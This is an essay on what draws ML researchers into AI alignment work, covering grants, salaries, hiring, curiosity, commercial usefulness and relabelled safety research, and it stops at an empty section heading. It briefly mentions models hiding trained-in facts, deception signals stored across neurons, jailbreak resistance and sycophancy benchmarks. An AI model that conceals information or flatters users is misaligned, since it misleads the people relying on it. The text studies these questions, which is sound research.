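Mancuso and Broström distinguish a funding effect, which comes from the money and the obligations attached to it, from an application effect, which comes from writing the proposal. Applying makes scientists read about the topic, think of projects and meet possible collaborators. Those who are turned down can look for money elsewhere or do a cheaper version of the project. If the application effect is real, a call for alignment research could influence many more people than it funds.

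A less encouraging explanation is that scientists already drifting towards a topic are more likely to apply when a call on it appears, so the losers moved because they already planned to. Comparing applicants with matched non-applicants cannot settle which explanation is right, because matching cannot fully correct for plans that nobody recorded. Mancuso and Broström's comparison of winners with losers is more informative about money, and it found no effect.

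Myers did find that winning a grant changed what scientists studied, at least for a while. The two studies differ in country, subjects and method, and his design better separates the effect of the grant from that of the application's quality. The Swedish panels may also have chosen people who were already close to the topic and so had less far to move. Still, neither study provides much evidence that a grant permanently moves a scientist to a subject she would otherwise have ignored.

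Being turned down for a grant may matter little to researchers who can get other funding. Receiving an NIH grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, probably because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The same may hold for established ML professors, who can often turn to companies or other funders. Students and independent researchers have fewer alternatives, as rmoehn found when two funds turned him down.

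Long-term funding for a person, not tied to a project, seems to give researchers more room to change direction. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had defined deliverables and little tolerance for failure. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved towards newer areas. When Fast Grants, a programme that awarded science funding quickly, surveyed its grantees, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders did not constrain them, and some of these would have moved to new topics. But HHMI scientists could choose any topic, so a funder that copied the model could not be sure that anyone would choose alignment.

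### How far medicine resembles machine learning

An ML researcher probably needs less money to change subject than a biomedical scientist does, because she has no animals to breed or specialized instruments to replace, and much of her code and mathematical training carries over. Someone who already trains language models can start testing them for deception on the same computers. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe also has a reason to move besides money. Few of the biomedical scientists Myers studied, who made their choices between 2002 and 2009, can have thought that human survival depended on the topic of a grant call.

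Other differences point the opposite way. An NIH grant pays for a laboratory's work, and the main alternative in medicine is often another grant. A frontier lab can offer an ML professor a high salary and more computing power than any university has. An alignment grant that pays for two doctoral students competes with that offer as well as other grants.

Researchers' strong preference for nearby topics seems likely to hold in both fields, because it fits the pivot penalty, the weaker results that tend to follow a move to a new topic. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found this penalty whatever the funding context. A grant can pay for the years of retraining, but it apparently does not prevent the penalty.

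In *Physics Today*'s "The promises and perils of a mid career pivot", established academics who changed field say a successful switch requires funding to branch out and a mentor in the new field. Abbott, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University quoted in the article, adds job security: "Tenure gives you the security to stick your neck out."

### What funders have offered

Since 2023 several organizations have offered money to people outside the field, and some said explicitly that newcomers were welcome.

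| Date | Offer | Sum | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | 20% of computing power, promised over four years | People OpenAI hired or moved to the team |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million in all, $100,000 to $2 million each | University groups, non-profits and individuals, with no alignment experience needed |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | About $40 million | Open call that began with a 300-word statement |
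| July 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | £15 million at launch, up to £1 million each | Researchers from many disciplines |
| 2026 | Anthropic's fellows programme | $3,850 a week for four months | No doctorate, ML experience or papers needed |
| Winter 2027 | MATS | $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals | Applicants with some research to show |

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants and less than a year after promising the team computing power for four years. Outside grantees could continue with the money they already had, but anyone who joined OpenAI for the promised computing power lost the main attraction of the job. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still makes grants. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, started a $10 million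 programme on the science of AI safety in 2025. Schmidt had also backed the OpenAI grants.

The individual grants in the table are all smaller than the $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30% change. If his figure applied to ML, a $40 million funding call could pay for only ten research groups to change that much. If groups already working close to alignment needed $500,000 each, the same call could pay for 80. Funders who want to move the most people will therefore choose those whose work is already closest to alignment, and who might well have started some alignment work anyway.

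None of these funders appears to have published how many of its grantees were new to alignment. A rule that no experience is needed shows that a funder wanted newcomers, but a panel that ranks proposals by quality will often prefer people who already know the subject. The funders could find out by using their own files to check what each winner and losing applicant published before the call, and again five years after it, since the effects Myers measured lasted almost that long. For the OpenAI grants, the second check would be in about 2029.

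### Whether research follows the money

Recorded grants for AI safety, including governance and training programmes as well as technical research, rose from roughly $21 million a year between 2014 and 2019 (about $128 million in total) to $121 million a year in 2022 and 2023 ($242 million) and $134 million a year from 2024 to mid-2026 ($335 million). Since about 2023, governments have provided more of this money than philanthropists.

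Some of the fastest-growing subjects received little of this money, so grants cannot have been the main cause of their growth. Only about $1 million of recorded grants went specifically to interpretability, yet the number of papers on tracing and probing the inside of models rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew even faster, from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because companies adopted it as a standard way of training chatbots.

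Comparing recorded grants with papers by topic misses some funding, because frontier labs pay their interpretability researchers from their own budgets, and a university group may study interpretability with a general grant. Money may therefore have mattered more as company salaries than as grants for a particular topic. Governance grants, by contrast, were ahead of governance publications. Recorded grants and papers on the same subject rarely rose in the same year.

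The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 offers another test of whether grants keep people in the field. FTX's charitable fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August that year. After the collapse the money stopped, and some recipients had to return their grants. The number of people working on technical AI safety still grew over the next three years, but ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse, other funders stepped in, and nobody seems to have traced what the individual grantees did next. Some may have gone back to their old subjects while many others arrived.

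### What a professor and an engineer would gain or lose

A researcher's own pay is easier to think about than her grants, because it can be compared with what she would otherwise earn. To find out whether money draws her into alignment, the right comparison is between the alignment post and the best other post she could get, although most people compare the new salary with the old one.

In this example, a professor earns $200,000 a year, a capabilities engineer at a frontier lab earns $500,000, and the lab pays its alignment and capabilities staff the same. These salaries are invented, and real offers vary widely. The example also uses the fellowship stipend Anthropic advertised for 2026, which comes to $65,450 over 17 weeks.

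| What she takes up | Professor on $200,000 | Lab engineer on $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The fellowship, for 17 weeks | No real change | Loses about $98,000 |
| An alignment post at the lab | Gains $300,000 a year | No change |
| A capabilities post at the lab | Gains $300,000 a year | No change |
| An alignment post at a university on $200,000 | No change | Loses $300,000 a year |

If a professor would earn $300,000 more a year at an AI lab, whether she worked on alignment or on capabilities (making models stronger), the money explains why she would leave the university but not why she would choose alignment. It would explain that choice only if she could get an alignment offer but no capabilities offer. Schulman, Bowman and Duvenaud all went to Anthropic, and high salaries, if they received them, would also be poor evidence about their interest in alignment.

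The engineer has no financial reason to move into alignment work within her company, and a strong financial reason not to leave the company for it. Shares add to the reason to stay. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, whereas someone who transfers to her employer's alignment team would normally keep hers. An engineer who takes the university post gives up 60% of her salary, so her stated concern about AI deserves more weight than the same concern from someone whose pay has gone up.

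A grant affects the professor differently, because it pays for students, staff and computing but adds little or nothing to her own salary. It can still gradually change what she works on. If she takes on two students to work on alignment, she has to read enough to supervise them, as Duvenaud did years before he made safety his main subject.

Stipends matter most to people without a salary, who probably include many of the MATS alumni for whom the money was decisive. Higher pay may also attract people who care more about the salary than the subject, a criticism discussed in a later section.

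### How many posts there are

Alignment is a small field. The equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on governance, communication and other non-technical questions, up from about 100. Technical posts grew by about 26% a year, but this added only about 100 posts each year, far fewer than the number of applications MATS receives in a single round.

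These figures are estimates for AI safety in general, of which alignment is one part. They count people working in the field, so they leave out posts that opened when somebody left. Many of the 300 additional people had never worked in ML before or came straight from a degree, so the number who switched from other ML work in those three years was probably well below 300. If 1% of the nearly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 had wanted to switch in one year, they would have needed about 200 posts or grants, twice the yearly growth in technical posts.

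Interviews from 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to join the field, and seven people who ran organizations or helped them hire. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience in technology, law, government, consulting, health care and other areas. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the attempt while supporting families. Seven of the 18 reached a point where they felt they could not keep trying.

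One organization received 670 applications for a single post. One applicant for a post managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months. A hiring manager said each round produced at least 20 candidates who seemed qualified to go further, which suggests a shortage of posts. But some posts stayed empty for months, and some organizations said they would rather leave a post vacant than hire the wrong person. They had trouble judging experience from outside their own circle, and AI-tailored résumés made this harder. So the way organizations hire causes part of the shortage, and more money for salaries would not fix that part.

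Most of these professionals were not ML researchers, and many wanted posts in operations, policy or communications. An engineer who can train and test language models may have a much easier time, because alignment teams already know how to assess her skills and she can get a job at a frontier lab while she looks for an alignment post. But Kidd reports that MATS turns away proficient researchers and engineers who then struggle to find anything better, which suggests that technical applicants face a milder form of the same problem.

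When qualified people outnumber posts, raising the pay for existing posts mostly attracts more applicants. Funding another post, or an experienced researcher's time to supervise two more newcomers, makes room for people who have already decided to move into the field. Supervisors take years to train, so a funder that doubles its budget in one year cannot expect to double the number of researchers in the next.

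## Curiosity and practical usefulness as motives

If a frontier lab pays its alignment and capabilities staff the same, salary cannot explain why someone there chooses alignment, but the work itself might. A researcher may enjoy working out how a trained model stores information, or she may need alignment methods to make her own models behave as intended. Neither motive requires much fear of catastrophe. Curiosity can also keep a researcher in her current field. Around 2017, Duvenaud decided to contribute to safety, but five years later he still spent most of his time on a topic he called a fun niche.

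### How a network stores more features than it has neurons

A well-known puzzle in interpretability, which a reader can work through by hand, is why a single neuron in a neural network can respond to several unrelated features of the input. Neurons are simple units arranged in layers, and each produces one number for each input. Researchers would like every neuron to respond to one feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, because they could then tell which features the model had detected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons do this, but that it seems to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and proper names.

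Such a neuron could be a sign of bad training, or the network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, and so store several features in the same neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It sounds impossible at first, since two numbers should have room for only two independent facts.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two numbers. If the first number stands for red and the second for blue, nothing is left for green. The network can instead give each colour an arrow, all three equal in length and evenly spaced around a central point. The red arrow ends at (1, 0), the green one at (−0.5, 0.87) and the blue one at (−0.5, −0.87). To store a mixture, the network adds the arrows of the colours in it.

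The network reads the mixture back by giving each colour a score. It multiplies the first stored number by the first number of that colour's arrow, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the two results. It then replaces negative scores with zero.

| Colours present | Stored numbers | Scores for red, green and blue | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | Red at full strength |
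| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | Red and green at half strength |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

The network recovers a single colour perfectly. If two are present, it identifies both correctly but recovers them at half strength. If all three are present, their arrows cancel, and the network cannot tell white (all three colours) from black (none). The trick therefore works only if few features are present at once. Language probably meets this condition, because a sentence about French wine is rarely also about baseball and tax law.

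Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks learn this solution on their own. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

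In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present gives each of its neighbours a false score of about 0.31. The network can remove these false scores by subtracting a little from every score before it sets the negative ones to zero.

The trick becomes far more powerful in larger networks. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A large model could store many more features than it has neurons, with slight interference between them. The neuron that responds to both cities and dates would do so because the directions for both features point partly along that neuron's axis.

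Elhage and colleagues also found that the networks switched abruptly into superposition, much as water freezes, as they varied how often the features were present. Some arrangements of the features matched shapes that geometers had long studied, and one pattern resembled an effect in quantum physics. The researchers had set out to learn why some neurons are easy to read, but they came to find their small networks "surprisingly interesting in their own right". They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

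How a model stores information also matters for safety. If a model stores signs of deception across hundreds of neurons, researchers won't find them by checking neurons one at a time. A researcher worried about safety and one curious about how models work could therefore run the same experiment and publish much the same paper.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues come close to being motivated purely by curiosity. All four work in mathematics departments, and they proved conditions under which a network can recover exactly which features are present. If the arrows representing the features are well spread out, the network always succeeds when the number of features present is at most about the square root of the number of neurons, so a layer of 10,000 neurons could handle on the order of 100 at once. If the features occur at random, it can usually handle many more.

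Their introduction begins with how the human brain stores information and doesn't mention any danger from AI. They point out that one of their intermediate results should interest specialists in frame theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such sets of arrows. They do not say why they took up the subject, but the puzzle evidently offered them something in their own field. As mathematicians, they would not count as switching from ML.

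### Two groups of interpretability researchers

Some ML researchers name curiosity as a reason. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describes his subject as the "grand and fundamental research problem of understanding how cognition works". He also says that understanding and controlling neural networks has become more urgent as they have grown more powerful.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the same question for partly different reasons. Researchers in natural language processing had begun publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar by 2016, and in 2018 they held a workshop that quickly became one of the most popular in their field. The second group grew out of work on image recognition. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his method,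 tracing how groups of neurons carry out a computation, from the usual one of highlighting the pixels that influenced an answer.

Olah and his colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many of those who followed came from outside language research or outside ML, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that arguments about existential risk often drew them in. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums and blogs or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up capabilities.

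The two groups used much the same methods, often without knowing it. Both looked for individual neurons that respond to a concept and trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal numbers to see what information those numbers contained. When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, several academics complained that they were rediscovering existing tools.

The newcomers also brought money and students, and many of the older group adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group and rely on papers and social media posts rather than a survey, so others might divide the groups differently. But they credit the newcomers with making the subject popular, and conclude that social responsibility, curiosity and the wish to improve tools motivate both groups.

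The groups have since grown closer. Bau and other university researchers wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organization Apollo Research. Saphra and Bengio both co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of interpretability's value for AI safety. The author lists don't show what brought each researcher to the subject.

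Curiosity may therefore have brought fewer academics into alignment than it seems. The older group was already studying how language models work before an alignment community took an interest in the question. Their research community changed much more than their subject did, and few of them switched by the definition used here.

### What scientists give up for work they like

People can easily claim to be curious, so it helps to know what they will give up for work they like. In 1998 and 1999 the economist Scott Stern tried to measure this among biologists by comparing the salaries offered by employers who let their researchers publish with those offered by employers who did not (*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, 1999).

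Simply comparing the salaries of scientists who can publish with those of scientists who can't would mislead, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a secretive company pays an average biologist $50,000. A brilliant biologist turns down $75,000 there and takes $60,000 at a company that lets her publish. Someone who saw only the jobs they took would think that freedom to publish comes with an extra $10,000, when she gave up $15,000 for it.

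Stern avoided this problem by asking biologists about all their job offers and comparing the offers each person received. After he excluded people with a single offer and jobs outside research, he had 66 people with 166 offers. Across the whole group, pay hardly differed between the two kinds of employer. But among each person's offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 on the average salary of about $60,000.

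The estimate rests on few cases. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, and only 123 offers had the data needed for this analysis, so at most about a dozen forbade it. When Stern left out academic jobs, the difference was smaller and only marginally significant.

Publishing also brings recognition and better jobs later, so a willingness to accept lower pay in order to publish is not a clean measure of curiosity. A willingness to accept lower pay in order to continue one's own research project is a closer measure. Job offers that allowed this also paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stern accounted for the type of employer and other features of the offer.

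Later work suggests that the average hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. *The Price of Silence*, their earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

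Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. They cost more to hire even for jobs that allowed it. An employer therefore cannot expect to hire the best people cheaply just by offering interesting work.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. An academic who turns down such an offer to keep her own research agenda gives up far more money than Stern's biologists did, although she may also be staying for tenure or her city.

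An engineer at a frontier lab who can move from training models to interpretability at the same salary may give up almost nothing by following her curiosity. Even a mild preference could be enough to make her move, so the move is little evidence of how strong her curiosity is.

### Krueger's account of why the field took up alignment

Krueger wrote in 2026 that safety and alignment raise the kind of novel, fundamental problems that scientists usually love, so it had always surprised him how few people in AI took them up purely out of intellectual curiosity. He thought the field became interested mainly because alignment methods made large language models useful.

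He dates the surge to 2020, shortly before he became a professor. At the time, companies and researchers could not reliably get models such as GPT-3 to use abilities the models already had.

Training on human feedback offered a way to do this. First, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, then learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model practises on many more questions than people could judge, and the training pushes it towards answers that the reward model rates highly. The resulting model answers a question instead of continuing the text in some unhelpful way, and a company can sell it.

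Researchers who wanted better language models now had a reason to work on alignment even if they had never worried about losing control of AI. Krueger recalls students who wanted to study alignment while their professors called it a waste of time, as had happened in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, he writes, the whole field accepted alignment as a core technical problem, but the usual attitude was that the problem posed no risk of extinction. Most researchers who took up alignment then did not seriously engage with that risk.

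He says that in 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had began telling him they were seriously worried about human extinction and asking him what to do. By his account, people first moved into alignment because the work was useful, and began to do so out of fear a year or two later.

This account is one participant's memory, written several years later. Krueger was known for worrying about extinction, so colleagues who shared the worry were more likely to seek him out than those who simply found the problems interesting. He now campaigns for a pause and thinks the popular methods do little to make AI trustworthy, which may incline him to see commercial motives behind them. "Purely" is also a strict standard, since few scientists choose a subject for only one reason.

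The rapid growth in papers on training with human feedback supports part of his account. Researchers wrote many of those papers to improve a product, so the papers are better evidence of usefulness as a motive than of how many people moved into alignment.

Not everyone in the field accepted the alignment problem. Many of the researchers in Gates's interviews and Field's survey had never heard of alignment or knew it only by name. Some of them may work on the same problem under another name, such as instruction following.

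His account also fits interpretability less well. Fear drew many of the newcomers to the subject, the academics were already curious about it, and it had no product as successful as the chatbot. The Stanford essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the subject by listing some of its practical uses. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. Induction heads are parts of a language model that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

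### Do the curious choose different problems?

A dispute in late 2025 offers some evidence about these motives. According to Wiblin, interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. By then Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, had come to think that it probably could not achieve its most ambitious aim, which was to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

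Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chose projects for their effect on safety. The team tests its methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety problem. For example, a task might be to uncover a fact that researchers have trained a model to hide.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that curiosity can lead to very effective work but warns that it can also lead researchers down "rabbit holes". It recommends setting a time limit on open exploration, then checking the results against a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought. Someone drawn to the field by curiosity may find this advice sensible but the resulting work dull.

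Bau disagreed at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compared the moment to a transformation that Venetian glassmakers went through in the 17th century. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would change the world, especially before they made them.

The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends trying to understand networks fully, but mainly because full understanding would make it easier to find out what is really going on in a model. Its author and Nanda's team both want useful results but disagree about how to get them, so motive alone does not determine which problem a researcher chooses.

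A researcher's motive may matter more when she leaves a problem than when she takes it up. Nanda's team left a problem once it looked less useful for safety, but its members still work on safety. A curious researcher might have kept working on the problem, and an observer who counted only interpretability papers would have thought her more committed than the team. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the alignment community turned away from interpretability, many interpretability researchers and some of the field's funding would leave, while other researchers would continue out of curiosity.

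People who came to alignment because it was useful may stop working on it sooner than those who fear a catastrophe. Krueger writes of a "ditch of danger", in which alignment works well enough to make AI very useful but not well enough to make it safe. A chatbot that behaves badly once in a million conversations may satisfy its owner, and a researcher who wanted a working product will then turn to the next thing that limits sales. The rare failures that remain matter most to researchers who fear a catastrophe.

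People motivated by fear don't always stay either. Coxon left research altogether because of his short timeline. There are no figures on how long people with each motive stay in alignment.

The 2025 dispute would make a good starting point for collecting data. Someone could ask everyone who published on reverse-engineering networks in 2023 and 2024 why they had started, then check what they were working on two years after the dispute. The check should record separately whether they still studied the same problem and whether they still worked on alignment, since people who started out of curiosity might be more likely to stay with the problem, while people who started out of worry might be more likely to stay in alignment. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other had left the problem, the study would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and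 the field may only just be large enough for that.

The researchers would be recalling their reasons after taking a side in the dispute, so their answers would need to be checked against other evidence. The introductions to their early papers could help, although an author may mention extinction on a forum and leave it out of a conference paper. Stern's method offers a better check for ML researchers who are now looking for work. A survey could ask them about every job offer they have received, including the pay, whether the work is on alignment, and how freely they could choose their problems.

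If researchers regularly accepted less money for alignment posts with little freedom, concern about AI would be a likelier reason than curiosity. Curiosity would be the better guess if they did so only for posts where they could choose their own problems. A survey of these choices would miss anyone who moved to an alignment team at the same lab for the same pay, because they gave up nothing it could measure.

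## Careerism and relabelled work

One explanation for moves into alignment is careerism. On this view, some researchers call their work safety research to get grants, jobs or standing, while the work itself stays the same or makes AI systems more capable. Since 2023, several funders have offered money to people with no alignment experience, which gives researchers a reason to use the label.

The accusation of careerism is about a researcher's motive and the accusation of relabelling is about the work, and either can be true without the other. An engineer may join an alignment team only for the salary and then do good alignment research. A professor may start putting "alignment" in the titles of papers she would have written anyway, because she thinks the word describes them.

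| | Her main subject becomes alignment | Her subject stays the same, or she advances capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Career is the main reason | A switch for career reasons | The case the critics have in mind |
| Something else is the main reason | A switch out of concern, curiosity or usefulness | An honest new label, or an honest mistake about what helps |

Outsiders can often tell from a researcher's papers whether the work has been relabelled, but they can rarely tell whether the motive was careerist. The best measurements cover only the work. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes claims about both work and motives in *What just happened?* (2026), an essay about the leading AI companies.

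### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether the standard tests of AI safety measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the team could combine the 12 results into one capability score, with weights that spread the models as widely as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

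They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The team called anything below 0.4 low.

| What a high score should show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
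| Knowing what people consider moral | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Usefulness for research on supervising very capable systems | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
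| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely rose with general ability. A company could raise its scores on the first four in the table just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the last three, so improving those scores would take more than training a larger model.

Some measures can even make a gain in accuracy look like a gain in honesty. A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence suggests. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model is equally confident in every answer, its score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus the accuracy multiplied by the error rate. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is 99% confident and right 95% of the time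 scores 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The second model gets a much better score even though it is overconfident and the first is not.

Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated with it at 0.20. A researcher who reported the Brier score could believe she had improved a model's calibration when she had only made it more accurate.

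These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues think that one older test, which uses questions chosen to fool the models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but the two are now correlated. When one of them cited the study in the discussion below Ngo's essay, a reader asked for figures on models from 2025 and 2026 but got no reply in the thread.

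*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, only four of which reported worst-case results or results under deliberate attack. A paper that reports only average performance is hard to distinguish from ordinary capabilities research. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that report such results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

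None of this shows why anyone chose a benchmark. The data describe only models, so they can't be used to distinguish a careerist from a sincere researcher who reported the same gain on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues suggest three ways capability work comes to pass as safety work: readers trust the label because a well-known safety team wrote the paper, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. They did not measure how often any of these happens. They found that Google DeepMind had reported a bias test as a safety measure although its scores correlated with general ability (0.77), but they called this a mistake.

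### Ngo's account of the leading labs

Ngo thinks that alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, but that they went wrong when they began to choose projects by asking whether the work would advance alignment more than capabilities. To answer that, a researcher has to guess what would have happened without her, and nobody can check the guess. If one answer leads to a well-paid job at the centre of events, she is likely to find it convincing. Ngo says that colleagues rarely challenged such answers because they were afraid to criticize powerful people and too ready to assume good faith.

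Around 2018 Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In practice, their engineering was mostly training on human feedback. Ngo sees very little difference between what they did and what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done in their place. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

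Ngo also remembers John Schulman describing WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment, including William Saunders, joined the project. Someone who was on the team around that time later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who worked at OpenAI at the time supports Ngo's account, and remembers arguing with colleagues that the honesty rationale was a poor one.

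Irving moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. The title of the Sparrow paper presented the work as improving alignment. Ngo says that Sparrow was important for Google's later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. The researchers had to build the assistant before they could make it safer, and Ngo calls the assistant the predecessor of Claude.

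Researchers at each company could say that somebody else would build a chatbot anyway. But the most likely rivals also employed people who had come to work on alignment, and they reasoned the same way. If three groups each go ahead only because they expect the other two to, the excuse is true for any one group, but no chatbot would be built if all three held back.

Some also argued that making easy improvements early was safer. If models stayed weak while companies accumulated chips, the companies could apply a later discovery to all those chips at once, and AI might improve dangerously fast. Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up whatever they wanted, such as algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that something else would limit progress later, so no limit remains once researchers have found reasons to speed up everything. A commenter replied that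 companies still have fewer chips if progress starts sooner, so AI will improve more slowly at each level of capability, even if it reaches the dangerous levels earlier.

Ngo's best evidence about motives concerns himself. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted an online post about the community's attitude to AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. These admissions reflect badly on him, so they deserve some weight. But he thinks most people who joined before him cared less about prestige, and he infers their motives from the arguments they accepted.

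### Objections from other researchers

Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to supervise very capable systems, replied below the essay. He agreed that alignment work had made AI products more valuable, but he thinks progress on alignment will almost inevitably help sell AI because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. He wants any judgment of whether the work did harm overall to count its benefits too, such as people still being able to roughly follow models' written reasoning. He also defended starting with human feedback, because without a simple method for comparison, a researcher testing a more complicated one could not tell what had caused an improvement.

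Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. This objection also limits his own case. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

Others doubted Ngo's explanation of the motives. One commenter argued that researchers can honestly disagree about whether capability gains are harmful because they make different assumptions, such as how much alignment work AI systems will eventually do themselves. Another pointed out that Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for a small organization that works on alignment theory, which is surprising if they wanted influence. Ngo replied that a few years at a lab bring most of the career benefits, so leaving does not conflict much with his account. But if careerists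 might either stay or leave, that choice is weak evidence of who is a careerist.

Ngo conceded some points. A commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had praised an early paper on human feedback for measuring how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet at the time. He also accepted that OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3 might exaggerate the effect of human feedback, and he withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to delay a paper that could speed up capabilities.

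Jan Kulveit's alignment group in Prague resisted these incentives in 2023, when it saw ways to get more out of language models and chose not to write about them. Kulveit said that nobody gives a group credit for work it decides not to do, and that his group had trouble keeping people and raising money for the next two years. He thinks people's beliefs tend to shift until the rewarded work seems harmless or even helpful, and that people seldom decide to do harm for money. If he is right, many researchers belong somewhere between the table's two rows, and asking them about their motives would not reveal careerism, because they would sincerely deny it.

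### Does the motive matter?

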